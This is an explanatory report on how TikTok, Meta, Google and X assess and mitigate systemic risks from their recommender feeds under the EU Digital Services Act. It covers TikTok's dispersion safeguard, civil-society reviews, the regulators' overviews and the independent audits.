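As Isola points out, this one set of ratings covers the whole category. Repeated exposure has no rating of its own, and neither do minors. Safeguards can work on one harm and fail on another. Suppose four harms each score 16 on the invented scale above before safeguards. Afterwards, three of them score 9, while repeated exposure stays at 16. The average is now 10.75, which is Medium. If the company rated the category by its worst harm, the result would still be Medium-High. A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether rabbit holes became any less of a problem.

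The probability rating is just as hard to reconstruct. Isola found limited information on how TikTok had examined what its feed shows people after they watch a first video on a sensitive theme. TikTok could have reported how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme, and whether these sequences keep people watching longer.

### How dispersion works, and the missing number

TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is dispersion. Its models avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that the rules permit but that may become a problem when seen repeatedly. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), which compares the EU reports of TikTok and Meta with documents from American lawsuits, lists borderline extreme dieting and fitness, adult nudity and sexual activity, and mental health narratives among the themes that TikTok disperses. TikTok can also make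 a topic ineligible for the For You feed altogether.

The public description does not cover the models themselves, but such a system would work roughly as follows. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, labels each video by theme. The recommender scores and ranks the candidate videos as usual. Before the next video appears, a rule compares its theme with those of the videos the user recently saw. If too many shared that theme, the rule moves the video down the ranking or drops it.

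The result then depends on how much repetition TikTok tolerates. Isola found that TikTok defines what dispersion targets but not this limit. The company writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". A flexible limit can be sensible, for instance if TikTok tightens it when a dangerous dieting trend takes off, but the wording would equally allow TikTok to loosen it.

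The possible limits vary widely. Suppose a user sees 400 videos a day, the typical number on the Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied, and all of the user's engagement signals point towards dieting videos. Each of the limits below would count as dispersion.

| Limit on one theme | Most videos on the theme in a day | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in a row | 200 | 73,000 |
| No more than one in five | 80 | 29,200 |
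| No more than one in twenty | 20 | 7,300 |

These figures hold only if the classifier recognises every dieting video. If it misses a third of them, perhaps because their creators talk about "discipline" and never mention food, the rule does not limit those videos.

### Removals and keyword filters as evidence

TikTok supports the Medium residual rating by citing videos it removed following user reports. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, it removed 20,766 such videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its dangerous activities and challenges policy.

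Those videos broke the rules, whereas dispersion applies to permitted videos. Isola therefore concludes that removal figures cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme. The two numbers could have been the same even if TikTok had switched dispersion off for those nine months.

Removals are ambiguous evidence even about prohibited videos. They might rise because moderators got better at finding such videos, or because people uploaded more of them. And since these removals followed user reports, somebody had usually seen the video first. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), a review by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), makes a similar objection to TikTok's claim that its rate of proactive removals is "a positive indicator of the efficacy" of its moderation. TikTok doesn't estimate how much violating material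 there was, how much it missed, or how many removals were mistakes. By ECNL's page references, TikTok repeats the "positive indicator" sentence on ten pages of the report, including page 64, which also has the removal figures for online engagement.

TikTok also offers tools that let users change their own feed, and for these it counts how many people use them. The most specific figure is that 2,619,937 EU users "had actively filtered hashtags/keywords" in March 2025, according to page 21 of the report, which Chapman and Steinberg quote. That is about 1.5% of TikTok's monthly users in the EU. The figure does not include people who used only other safety tools.

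The 1.5% figure counts someone who blocked "weight loss" the same as someone who blocked the name of a television series to avoid spoilers. It doesn't include how many of those people were minors or whether the unwanted theme went away, and the theme may have kept appearing if creators used other words for it. The share may be low because most people have no use for the tool, so it can't establish whether the filter works.

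In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's diversification measures do not reduce repetition enough, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports.

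### What is known about the screen-time tools

The rated category includes extended use, so TikTok's screen-time tools also count towards the Medium rating. The app has a daily limit of 60 minutes, which is on by default for minors and optional for adults. Other measures include a screen-time dashboard, break reminders, an evening wind-down feature, and "Time Away", which lets parents block the app at certain hours. TikTok also stops push notifications to 13-to-15-year-olds after 9 p.m. and to 16- and 17-year-olds after 10 p.m.

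Chapman and Steinberg found that the EU report gives few details on whether any of this works. The American court documents contain much more, but much of that material comes from experts the plaintiffs hired. It also mostly concerns users in the United States, and some of it is undated or predates the newest tools. The defendants say they have not yet had a full opportunity to present other evidence or interpretations. The documents are therefore a better guide to what TikTok can measure than to the habits of European teenagers in 2025.

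According to one of these experts, 77–91% of users had daily limit reminders between January 2024 and January 2025, which TikTok had switched on by default. About 1.5% used screen-time breaks, and 0.7–1.8% used sleep reminders. In an undated internal study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos that told them to take a break.

High adoption did not guarantee a large effect. TikTok ran A/B tests of its screen-time tools, and one expert puts the reduction in minors' use at about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. A 10-minute reduction is about 4% for a teenager at the 90th percentile, who spent about 242 minutes a day on the app, but nearly 10% for the average user whom TikTok predicted to be under 15, who spent 1.74 hours. Plaintiffs also cite an internal message in which TikTok's head of research and development was willing to "accept a 5% drop in stay time" for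 minors and excessive users. A product manager described tracking the tools against that limit. If this account is right, TikTok tested the tools partly to make sure that they did not reduce use by more than it was willing to accept.

Even a good screen-time tool would do little about rabbit holes. A user who stops 10 minutes earlier sees fewer videos about sadness, but those videos make up the same share of the feed.

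### Evidence that would have supported a Medium rating

Isola treats a safeguard against rabbit holes as effective if it reduces how often and for how long people receive runs of similar recommendations that are harmful because of the repetition. TikTok could check much of this in its own logs. An ordinary two-week test is long enough because exposure, unlike well-being, changes within days.

The most useful number would be the share of users in each age group whose feed in a given week contained more than a stated proportion of videos on one sensitive theme. An average could hide a small group who saw little else. Suppose dieting videos made up over a quarter of the feed for 3% of teenagers without dispersion and 1% with it. Among 10 million teenage users, dispersion would reduce the number affected from 300,000 to 100,000. Readers could still dispute a rating of Medium for the remaining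 risk, but they would have a figure to base their argument on.

Finding the "without" figure takes an experiment. TikTok could compare the current limit with a stricter one, or run the test on adults, since few people would defend switching off a safeguard for children. It would also need to check its classifier by having people label a random sample of permitted videos and reporting how many the classifier missed. For the keyword filter and other controls, the relevant measure is how far the unwanted theme's share of the feed falls after someone uses them, and whether it is still down a month later.

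Outsiders have tried a crude version of the exposure measurement. Amnesty International's *France* (2025) describes three manually operated test accounts, registered as 13-year-olds, that were used to watch the sad videos TikTok offered. Within 15 to 20 minutes, their feeds consisted almost entirely of videos about mental health, up to half of them depressive. Three accounts used to follow a theme deliberately can't show how common such feeds are, but TikTok could measure that across all its users.

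None of this would show that anyone feels better; TikTok would need long-running holdout groups and surveys for that. It already has more direct evidence of extended use. According to internal studies in the American documents, 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were on the app between midnight and 5 a.m. The European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok disregarded important indicators of compulsive use in its assessment. A company with neither kind of evidence could still publish a rating, as long as it stated how uncertain it was.

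### The same step at X, Meta and YouTube

In its 2024 report, X describes inherent risk as "a function of probability and severity" and then sorts risks into three tiers by how much risk remains after safeguards. Critical or high residual risks go into Tier 1, medium ones into Tier 2, and low or negligible ones into Tier 3. ECNL objects that X discloses no thresholds or criteria for the tiers. Without them, an outsider cannot check whether a particular risk is medium.

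Meta scores many more risks than TikTok, but repeated exposure is harder to find among them. Its 2025 reports treat recommender systems as an "influencing factor" across all risks, and physical and mental well-being is not a separate risk area either. Meta explains, in a passage that Isola quotes, that effects on health can arise in every problem area, so it includes them in each area's severity score. But the problem areas mostly follow Meta's content rules, as Bernard observed of the reports published in late 2024. A run of permitted videos breaks none of those rules, so its effects on health may not be counted in any severity score.

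Meta does describe changes to its ranking, and says it does not amplify certain low-quality or sensitive material even when its rules allow it. Bernard also points to Meta's statement that it was moving away from signals such as the number of comments and shares when ranking recommendations. That amounts to changing the weights in the scoring formula, which changes the feed's design more directly than a break reminder does. Like TikTok, however, Meta uses removals as evidence. Facebook removed 6.8 million items under its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in the first quarter of 2025. Chapman and Steinberg ask whether that is a lot or a little, but Meta does not give readers the information to tell.

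Google comes closest to treating the feed as a possible cause of harm. Almost half of the 40 risks in its first published list concern the "design and functioning" of its services, and its discussion of YouTube mentions harms that resemble addiction. But Google published no table of ratings, and Bernard found only phrases, such as a "significant inherent risk" that becomes a "much lower residual risk". ECNL quotes almost the same words from YouTube's 2025 report, where they refer to privacy.

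TikTok writes about dispersion and Meta about ranking, so ECNL's claim that platforms share no information about algorithms other than those for moderation is too sweeping. Most of what the companies leave out is numerical data.

### Why the thresholds stay private

The companies have said little publicly about why they publish labels without thresholds, so any account of their reasons is partly inference. The DSA gives them some justification, since it allows redactions for confidentiality and security. If TikTok revealed exactly how its classifier recognises a dieting video, some creators would learn to evade it. That risk is a weaker reason to hide the limit on repetition, because creators don't control which other videos a user has just seen. It is hardly a reason to withhold a statistic such as the share of teenagers above the limit.

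A published number would also soon be out of date if the limit kept changing, though TikTok could print the date next to it. A better reason for caution, suggested by Google's remark about the imprecision of inherent risk, is that exact-looking thresholds could make rough judgements seem like measurements. But the roughness of those judgements is an equally good reason to distrust the one-word labels.

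Lawyers for business put more of the blame on the legislation. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, argues in a client briefing that a regulated firm should know with reasonable certainty how to comply, and that neither the Act nor any guidance defines the relevant risks clearly enough. Addictive design, for example, appears only in the recitals. A company that publishes a threshold therefore sets itself a standard nobody asked for, and the Commission may later hold the company to it.

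Bernard suggests that detail can also bring civil claims and bad publicity, and that platforms might not volunteer it without very specific guidance from the regulators. TikTok settled one American lawsuit just before trial in January 2026 and still faces hundreds of others, in which plaintiffs could quote any damaging figure it had published in Europe.

Regulators and auditors see more than the public does, so a company may have set a threshold that the published version omits. But Google's auditor, EY, recommended that the company document its scoring well enough for someone else to repeat it. Bernard takes this to mean that even the internal records were not good enough for that.

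## What do the published assessments show across platforms and years?

Readers can't check a single label such as TikTok's "Medium", but they can compare several companies' reports, or one company's reports over several years, to see whether companies treat the feed as a cause of harm and whether they publish any figure that would rise or fall with the harm. Five reviews have attempted this since the first reports came out in late 2024. They found that the reports became better organised between 2023 and 2025, but that companies still blamed most harm on people who misuse the platforms. None of the five mentions a platform that has published a time series (the same measurement repeated year after year) for any harm that develops slowly.

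### Who read which reports

The broadest early review is the *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) by the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, an informal coalition of civil-society organisations, academics and technologists. It covers the reports on Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X. *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025), published the same month, covers the same six services, but only their effects on elections and public debate. The two organisations behind it, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, followed it with *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), which added LinkedIn.

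Of the five reviewers, only ECNL read all three years of reports, and it focused on fundamental rights. What to Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026) has the narrowest subject, the services through which creators earn money on a platform.

| Review | Services | Reports | What the reviewers looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Civil Society Coordination Group | Six | First batch: mostly Year 1, but Year 2 for Facebook and Instagram | Useful practices, risks from design, verifiable claims, consultation |
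| Reich and Calabrese | The same six | The same batch | Risks to civic discourse and elections |
| *From First to Second Iteration* | Those six and LinkedIn | Year 3 | Four benchmarks on civic discourse |
| ECNL | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | Years 1 to 3 | Effects on fundamental rights |
| What to Fix | Those five, Snapchat and LinkedIn | Year 3 | Five criteria on monetisation |

All five wrote before the 2026 assessments fell due for publication, at around the end of November 2026.

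Most of these reviewers campaign for stricter oversight and have a grievance about consultation. The Coordination Group and its two partner networks include nearly 200 organisations and academic researchers, and the group writes that no company consulted any of them for the first assessments. The reviews also overlap, since ECNL belongs to the Coordination Group and its reading of the first round fed into the group's analysis. Five similar verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) is less critical and calls the first round "an important step forward".

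The reviewers also had only the public versions of the reports. Reich and Calabrese understood these to be very close to what the Commission received. If so, redaction is a minor problem for most companies. But X blacks out many of its content moderation figures, according to *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025), which compared the 2025 reports with those from the year before.

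### Misuse by users, or design by the company

In its first published report, Google was concerned about "highly motivated bad actors seeking to misuse our services". The concern is valid, since coordinated fake accounts exist, but a company that looks only for misuse will respond mainly with moderation, which does little about posts that its rules allow.

The Coordination Group found that companies were more willing to describe ranking as a way to reduce harm than as a source of it. Google wrote that ranking high-quality content higher is a more proportionate response to harmful content than removing it. Meta wrote that it limits the role of shares and comments in spreading posts on sensitive topics. If giving less weight to shares reduces the harm, the earlier weight presumably contributed to it. Microsoft came closer to admitting this in its assessment of Bing, acknowledging that the search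 engine's recommender systems could contribute to several kinds of systemic risk.

Companies have sometimes had stronger evidence than their reports reflect. The Coordination Group cites a leaked internal Facebook report from 2020, which found that the platform's own recommendations led to 64% of joins to violent extremist groups. The group also describes a 2021 study by Twitter (now X) and academics, which found that personalised ranking in seven countries benefited mainstream right-wing parties at least as much as left-wing ones, and often substantially more. X cited the study in its 2023 assessment, but as evidence that a recommender's effects are difficult to establish.

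X had a point, because showing people more posts from one side doesn't necessarily change their minds, and the experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues found such a change wasn't published until 2026. However, Article 34 also covers foreseeable effects, and a company that knows its ranking favours some parties can foresee that this might matter in an election. X could have treated the uncertainty as a reason to investigate further, but Reich and Calabrese found that it only vaguely promised more studies.

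By Year 3 the explanation had changed little. *From First to Second Iteration* rates each company on four benchmarks, using a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". The first two are whether the company examines its own design, including ranking, as a source of risk, and whether it looks beyond elections and disinformation to risks such as polarisation and the silencing of minorities. The other two are whether outsiders could judge its safeguards from the report, and how open it is about its staff and consultations.

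| Company | Own design | Breadth of civic risks | Safeguards open to checking | Staff and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company scored above "Limited", the middle of the scale, on anything. LinkedIn considered whether its design might make harm worse, then concluded that its professional character largely protects it. TikTok acknowledged that its recommender can spread posts very fast but disclosed no negative findings or empirical study. The 2025 analysis gave no such scores, so the table can't show whether any company improved.

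Payment is also part of a platform's design, because creators have more reason to adapt to a feed if they are paid for views. What to Fix checked whether companies had assessed the risks that payments encourage harmful content, that the money goes to harmful people, and that creators are harmed by being cut off. The scores ranged from 1 out of 20 for LinkedIn to 7 for X. They cover only what each company wrote about monetisation, not the recommender itself, and a higher score doesn't mean a safer service. X scored highest, but by ECNL's count it had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages.

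### Elections instead of everyday debate

When the platforms discussed risks to public debate, they mostly wrote about elections. Reich and Calabrese found that Google discussed elections but not civic discourse more generally, although the DSA names both. TikTok listed disinformation as its only electoral risk, whereas the two organisations' earlier work had identified six others. Facebook covered risks to civic discourse and elections in 11 of its 19 "problem areas", but still focused mainly on disinformation.

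Instagram's assessment was almost a copy of Facebook's, even though Instagram has younger users and relies more on images and influencers. A year later, the reviewers still found the two reports nearly identical.

Companies may focus on elections partly because an election has a date and known threats, and a team can be put in charge of it. The Commission's detailed guidelines on elections can't explain the narrow focus of the first reports, because most of those reports covered periods before the guidelines appeared. A report organised around elections is much more likely to record that a company removed a network of fake accounts before a vote than that people became more contemptuous of their neighbours in the four years between votes.

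X's Year 3 report was somewhat broader. It discussed more clearly than its competitors' reports how some users stop speaking for fear of abuse and others see only one side of an issue. The reviewers objected that X often treated these as harms to individuals rather than to democratic debate as a whole.

### Addictive design and minors

In the first batch of assessments, Google was the only company in the Coordination Group's sample that clearly named addiction as a risk of its own design. It considered the risk that YouTube "stimulates behavioural addictions in children" and listed break reminders, bedtime reminders and the automatic disabling of autoplay on supervised accounts and in the YouTube Kids app as measures against it. Neither the assessment nor the audit report mentions how Google evaluated these measures, and Reich and Calabrese add that the measures appear to cover only children.

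The other companies were vaguer. Meta used the term "problematic use" once in its 95-page Facebook report, as background to a safeguard. It mentioned time management tools in its Instagram report but didn't name the risk they were meant to reduce, and readers had to follow an outside link and search another site to learn what the tools were. TikTok offered screen-time tools for minors but didn't discuss how its own design might be habit-forming.

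X's assessment shows the clearest mismatch between a risk and its safeguard. X warned that heavy use of social media may increase the risk of depression, anxiety and self-harm, then cited its policy against posts that encourage suicide or self-harm. That policy might protect users from some harmful posts, but it does nothing to reduce heavy use.

Over the next two years, TikTok added well-being to its risk categories, but Meta did not. Isola found that Meta's 2025 reports on Facebook and Instagram contained no dedicated analysis of engagement-driven design and no concrete measures against excessive use, such as screen-time limits.

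Several companies have also played down the number of children they serve. TikTok wrote in 2023 that its service was not specifically aimed at minors or predominantly used by them. X rejected recommendations from its auditor on similar grounds, arguing that minors are a very small proportion of its account holders. LinkedIn argued in 2025 that its service is not really for children, which is more believable for a site about jobs. Even a small proportion can be a large number of children, since 1% of a service with 45 million users is 450,000 people.

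### What changed between Year 1 and Year 3

The reports have improved most clearly in structure. In the first round, most of the reports ECNL read had no section on fundamental rights and scattered their remarks on the subject through other chapters. By the later rounds, every platform in its sample except YouTube had such a section. The companies also acknowledged more often that safeguards can themselves cause harm, for instance when automated moderation removes lawful posts, but ECNL found no rigorous analysis of this.

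A report's length is a poor measure of progress. ECNL says each report is over 100 pages long, slightly more than the Coordination Group counted for Facebook in 2024. None of the reviewers compares lengths from year to year. The Coordination Group thought some reports should be shorter. For example, the first half of the Google Search assessment describes general company programmes without explaining how they relate to the DSA.

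In their 2025 assessments, companies added more material on minors than on any other subject, according to Bernard. He noticed that they tended to add detail on topics that the DSA's text and the Commission's guidance emphasise, such as researcher access and appeals. This suggests that guidance affects what companies write, but it doesn't show whether guidance affects their feeds.

ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in content over the three years, and *From First to Second Iteration* describes the Year 3 reports as "a consolidation rather than a step in a learning process". ECNL studied fundamental rights and the other review covered civic discourse, but neither systematically studied physical and mental well-being, where TikTok changed the most. Their conclusions are credible for the subjects they cover but too negative about TikTok's treatment of repeated exposure. TikTok improved its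 description of that risk, though it did not publish a measurement.

Comparisons between years are also weak because, as Bernard points out, companies keep changing their categories, data and methods. If a paragraph disappears from one year's report to the next, the company may have abandoned a measure or only shortened the text. Open Terms Archive's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive* at least preserves the wording, by keeping independent copies and recording any changes companies make after publication.

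### Commitments that US platforms dropped in 2025

Some of the missing paragraphs match known changes. In early 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hate speech, allowing more derogatory language, particularly about immigrants and transgender people, and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Its 2025 assessment renames the risk of "hate speech" as "hateful conduct" and gives less prominence to fact-checking, though it still lists it as a measure. In 2024 Meta cited civil rights training for most full-time employees as a safeguard. Bernard found that the 2025 report no longer mentions the training or the Civil Rights team, which Meta had disbanded.

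In its assessment, Google replaced the words "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information". It removed several sections on false claims about elections, as well as a reference to the World Health Organization as a source of medical information. It didn't mention that YouTube had taken gender identity out of its hate speech policy. LinkedIn likewise didn't mention that it had dropped its ban on misgendering, and it reduced its earlier discussion of vaccine misinformation to a category in an appendix chart.

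X had fewer protections left to drop. Its first assessment listed blocking among the features that protect users from gender-based violence, but in 2024 the company let blocked accounts see a user's public posts again. TikTok, the only company in the comparison based outside the United States, instead added gender identity to its list of hate speech categories and gave more detail on fact-checking.

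These changes concern moderation more than ranking, but they still affect the feed because posts that the rules no longer prohibit may become eligible for recommendation. If a company drops a safeguard, its residual risk rating should rise, or the company should explain why it hasn't. Meta gave a limited explanation, writing that it had assessed the risks before relaxing its rules and had adopted "reasonable, proportionate, and effective mitigations", using the language of Article 35.

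### Why nobody can plot a trend

The ratings can't show a trend because they don't have a consistent meaning from year to year. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compared the scales in the 2024 reports. Snapchat scored severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google used no scale. The tiers also run in opposite directions. Facebook gave child sexual abuse material an inherent rating of tier 5, which fell to tier 2 after safeguards, so a lower number means less risk, whereas X puts the worst risks in Tier 1.

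Facebook's residual ratings, which measure the risk left after safeguards, also seem too coarse to show a trend. Watolla reports that child sexual abuse material was in tier 5 before safeguards, hate speech in tier 4 and copyright infringement in tier 2, and that all three were in tier 2 after safeguards. If one of these risks grew by 10% a year, its tier might not change for a long time.

Platforms can publish figures that are comparable over time when they choose to or are required to. YouTube's transparency report for the first half of 2025 lists 483,750 complaints about moderation decisions, of which 247,357 (about 51%) led to a reversal. At TikTok the share was about 43%. Anyone can compare these figures with those for the next six months, but ECNL found no serious discussion in the risk assessments of why so many appeals succeed.

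In its 2025 report, X concluded that the labels it puts on posts whose reach it restricts were about 99% accurate, because users appealed against about 2% of the labels and X overturned 1% of those it reviewed on appeal. Of every 100,000 labels, users challenged about 2,000 and X overturned about 20. The other 98,000 may have been correct, or users may not have noticed them or bothered to appeal. The 99% figure also leaves out posts that should have had a label and didn't.

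The Coordination Group listed figures that would be more useful. It asks companies to estimate each safeguard's effect on scale (how many people see risky material, and how often), cause (how much of it the platform recommended) and nature (how concentrated it is, and whether vulnerable people see more of it). It also asks for the distribution of daily time spent on the service, with separate figures for minors, and how much of that time falls during school or sleeping hours.

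For a recommender, the most important estimate is how much of the exposure its recommendations caused. Suppose teenagers see 10 million videos about extreme dieting in a month, 6 million because the platform recommended them and 4 million because they followed the creators. A year later they see 9 million, of which the platform recommended 7.2 million. A company that published only the total could report a 10% fall, even though the share its feed was responsible for had risen from 60% to 80%.

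In separate reports under the EU's disinformation code, TikTok and YouTube have published figures on exposure to misinformation that breaks their rules. Meta includes the number of people exposed in its method for scoring risks, but doesn't publish the numbers. The reviewers found no comparable figures for permitted material in a feed, even though platforms are able to measure exposure. A series of such figures would be a first step towards assessing harm, though exposure alone doesn't establish it.

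### The companies' side of the argument

According to the Coordination Group, companies have given two main reasons for publishing so little data. They say the data may contain trade secrets or help people abuse the service, and that the DSA doesn't explicitly require companies to support their claims about safeguards with additional data.

The group has a good answer to the first reason. It suggests that auditors should see the exact weights in a ranking formula, while the public sees only which quarter of the list each signal falls into when ranked by weight. If a platform uses 20 signals to rank posts, readers would learn that shares are among the top five, but not their exact weight. Readers could also see if shares dropped into the second quarter of the list the next year, but competitors wouldn't get the formula.

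The group's answer to the second reason is weaker because it relies on recital 40, which mentions the "safety and trust" of users but, like all recitals, creates no duties. The companies seem to be right that no article lists the figures they must publish. However, Article 35 requires safeguards to be effective, and an assessment without evidence of this gives the Commission reason to demand the data separately. Reich and Calabrese make this point and add that separate demands would defeat the purpose of the reports. They, ECNL and *From First to Second Iteration* all call for the Commission to specify what data it expects, which would settle the legal dispute more reliably than recital 40 can.

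Companies also use the reports to defend themselves. Meta complains that countries disagree about whose speech is illegal, for instance that of groups seeking independence for a territory, and that "legal restrictions" prevent it from using some detection tools in Facebook Groups. Bernard thinks some of this frustration may be justified. TikTok, which the Commission was investigating over the Romanian elections of 2024–25, describes at length how it tried to prevent interference in them.

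As evidence of consultation, companies cite forums that the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry body, organised with the Global Network Initiative. ECNL says that participants published recommendations afterwards, but that the companies don't explain what they did with them.

### The regulators' own overviews

Article 35(2) requires regulators to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks, with best practices for reducing them. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators and the Commission work together, has published two overviews, the first on 18 November 2025 and the second dated 1 July 2026.

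The first EU overview of systemic risks drew on the platforms' reports and on outside research. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, reads it as a recap of what companies and outside groups had already said publicly, with recommender systems as a recurring theme. Both the companies and the outside groups had raised the concern that these systems could promote harmful or illegal content to increase engagement. Scott also notes that regulators still depended on the companies to flag problems.

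The Board declined to judge whether any company complied with the law, or to call any of the listed measures good practice. Some readers missed this. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* reports in its headline that the Commission considers the platforms' management of risks "generally effective". *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), from Poland's regulator UKE, describes the overview as presenting "a set of effective measures", a more surprising misreading because it comes from a national regulator. *From First to Second Iteration* warns that platforms may also take the Board's restraint as a sign that small procedural improvements will satisfy it.

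Watolla, a researcher at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, gives the most detailed critique of the Board's report. The report's chapter on risks follows the DSA's list in order, so it is unclear how the Board decided which risks were prominent. Readers can't trace most claims to a source. The Board also doesn't compare the companies' ratings, examine differences between countries or evaluate any safeguard.

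One of her objections appears to rest on a misreading. She argues that the Board covers only risks that have already materialised and neglects foreseeable ones. But according to the sentence she quotes, the overview "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", which seems to mean the opposite. This is arguably worse for slow harms, because the Board lists what might happen without claiming to know whether it has.

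The second overview covers reports that companies submitted between February 2025 and February 2026. The Board is more direct about design this time, writing that business models aimed at maximising engagement may lead companies to make design choices that aggravate systemic risks. It names recommender systems as a risk factor for compulsive use and for harm to minors' mental health. It now lists safeguards by type of service, whereas social media and online shops previously shared a list. The measures include switching off infinite scroll and autoplay by default for minors. The Board still endorses none of them and says that nothing in the document is guidance on how to comply.

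In its first overview, the Board expected later editions to show over time which risks are the most prominent and recurrent. But they would only show how often companies and campaigners write about each risk. Companies wrote more about minors in 2025, after regulators had made protecting minors a priority, and they would probably have done so whether children were faring better or worse.

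## What do the independent audits test, and what have they found?

The regulators' overviews depend on what companies choose to write, but auditors can read the unredacted risk assessment, question engineers and run tests on the feed itself. So far they have mostly used this access to check whether a company has a procedure for assessing risks and follows it. In 2025 they found most platforms compliant with the risk duties, often while suggesting improvements, but they gave no opinion on those duties for several social networks under investigation. Their published reports contain very little about how any feed affects its users.

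### Who audits, and who pays

Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. Albert (2025) found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which were published in late 2024. According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), EY audited five of the eight social media services in that round (Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat), KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X.

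*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed audit rules. Before hiring a firm, the platform must check that it is independent, has no conflict of interest and understands systems such as recommenders. The firm can subcontract work to specialists. It should not also sell the platform related services, such as advice on internal controls, but it may have audited the platform's financial accounts. The platform must not influence the auditor's methods, and the audit report must include their contract as an annex.

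These rules entered into force in February 2024, about halfway through the first audited year, so the first auditors began work before the rules were binding.

### How sure an auditor has to be

An auditor must reach each opinion with a "reasonable level of assurance", which the Commission defines as high but not absolute, with no percentage attached. The auditor first estimates the chance of reaching a wrong verdict on each duty, and should test more where that chance is high, for instance because the company's own checks are weak. In audit reports, "inherent risk" means the risk that a company breaks a rule, whereas in a platform's own assessment it means the risk to society before safeguards.

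The first auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts, as Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). They list five techniques that come from financial auditing:

- Inspection is the examination of records, such as policies, samples of code or system settings.
- Observation means watching somebody carry out a procedure.
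- Inquiry means asking knowledgeable people, typically the company's managers.
- Confirmation means getting corroborating evidence directly from a third party.
- Re-performance means carrying out a procedure again, independently, to see whether it works as documented.

An auditor checking TikTok's Medium rating for online engagement risks could inspect the scoring criteria, ask who set them and redo the calculation. These checks could reveal an arithmetic mistake or a score that nobody had approved, but not whether a probability of "Likely" was right, because that depends on what happens to users.

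Solarova and colleagues also point out that these techniques suit systems that stay the same between audits. A procedure for approving invoices that works in March will usually still work in June, but a recommender changes constantly because it learns from new data and engineers adjust it.

### Testing the controls or testing the feed

An internal control is a measure a company uses to make sure it complies with a rule. Suppose a platform requires its safety team to approve every major ranking change. To test this control, an auditor might pick 40 changes and check whether the team approved each one. If it did, the control passes, even if the team approved a change that doubled the number of dieting videos in teenagers' feeds. The auditor would have to count the videos to discover that increase.

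The delegated regulation requires auditors to test the controls for every duty. They must also analyse information about whether the company actually complies, "including as regards algorithmic systems". But they are required to run measurements and experiments on the systems themselves only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary. Direct checks of compliance, which auditors call "substantive", can consist of analysing documents without trying out the feed.

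Holznagel argues that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have given auditors ample reason to doubt the risk assessments of large feeds. The regulation lists "external indications" as one ground for doubt, though its examples are official reports and guidance. Auditors can also run tests when they have no doubts, and the recitals suggest simulated environments, data scraping and adversarial testing, in which the tester tries to make a system fail.

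In its first audit of YouTube, EY inspected the non-public scoring criteria, thresholds and reasoning behind the company's risk ratings. Holznagel could not tell from the report whether EY had questioned any of them. EY also checked YouTube's transparency in a way outsiders cannot, by comparing the recommender's code and documentation with the company's public explanation. It found that the main parameters matched.

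In the same report, however, EY wrote that it gave no opinion or assurance of any kind about how the algorithmic systems are designed, run and monitored. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn, and calls this a white flag. The firms may only have been refusing to guarantee complicated software in general, since EY said it had examined the algorithms as far as each legal duty required. Even so, the disclaimer removes much of what a reader would want from the audit, because the recommender's design and operation are a large part of what the company has to assess under Articles 34 and 35.

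One rule could bring audits closer to monitoring outcomes. To judge whether a mitigation measure is effective, auditors must compare how the risk was "addressed" before and after the company introduced the measure. For a rabbit hole, they could compare how many teenagers saw long runs of similar videos in each period. But the wording also allows them to compare the company's procedures in each period instead.

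### What the opinions add up to

An opinion of "positive with comments" means the company complied, but the auditor either commented on the company's benchmarks or recommended improvements that do not affect the verdict.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from late 2025, on 21 platforms and two search engines. KPMG audits platforms, including TikTok, so it is partly assessing its own work and has an interest in audits appearing worthwhile. Anyone can check its counts against the published reports, but its explanations for them deserve more caution.

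Across all duties, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second. Positive opinions with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative opinions from 11% to 6%. KPMG describes this as steady improvement, which is plausible for duties such as transparency reporting, where companies had a year to fix known mistakes.

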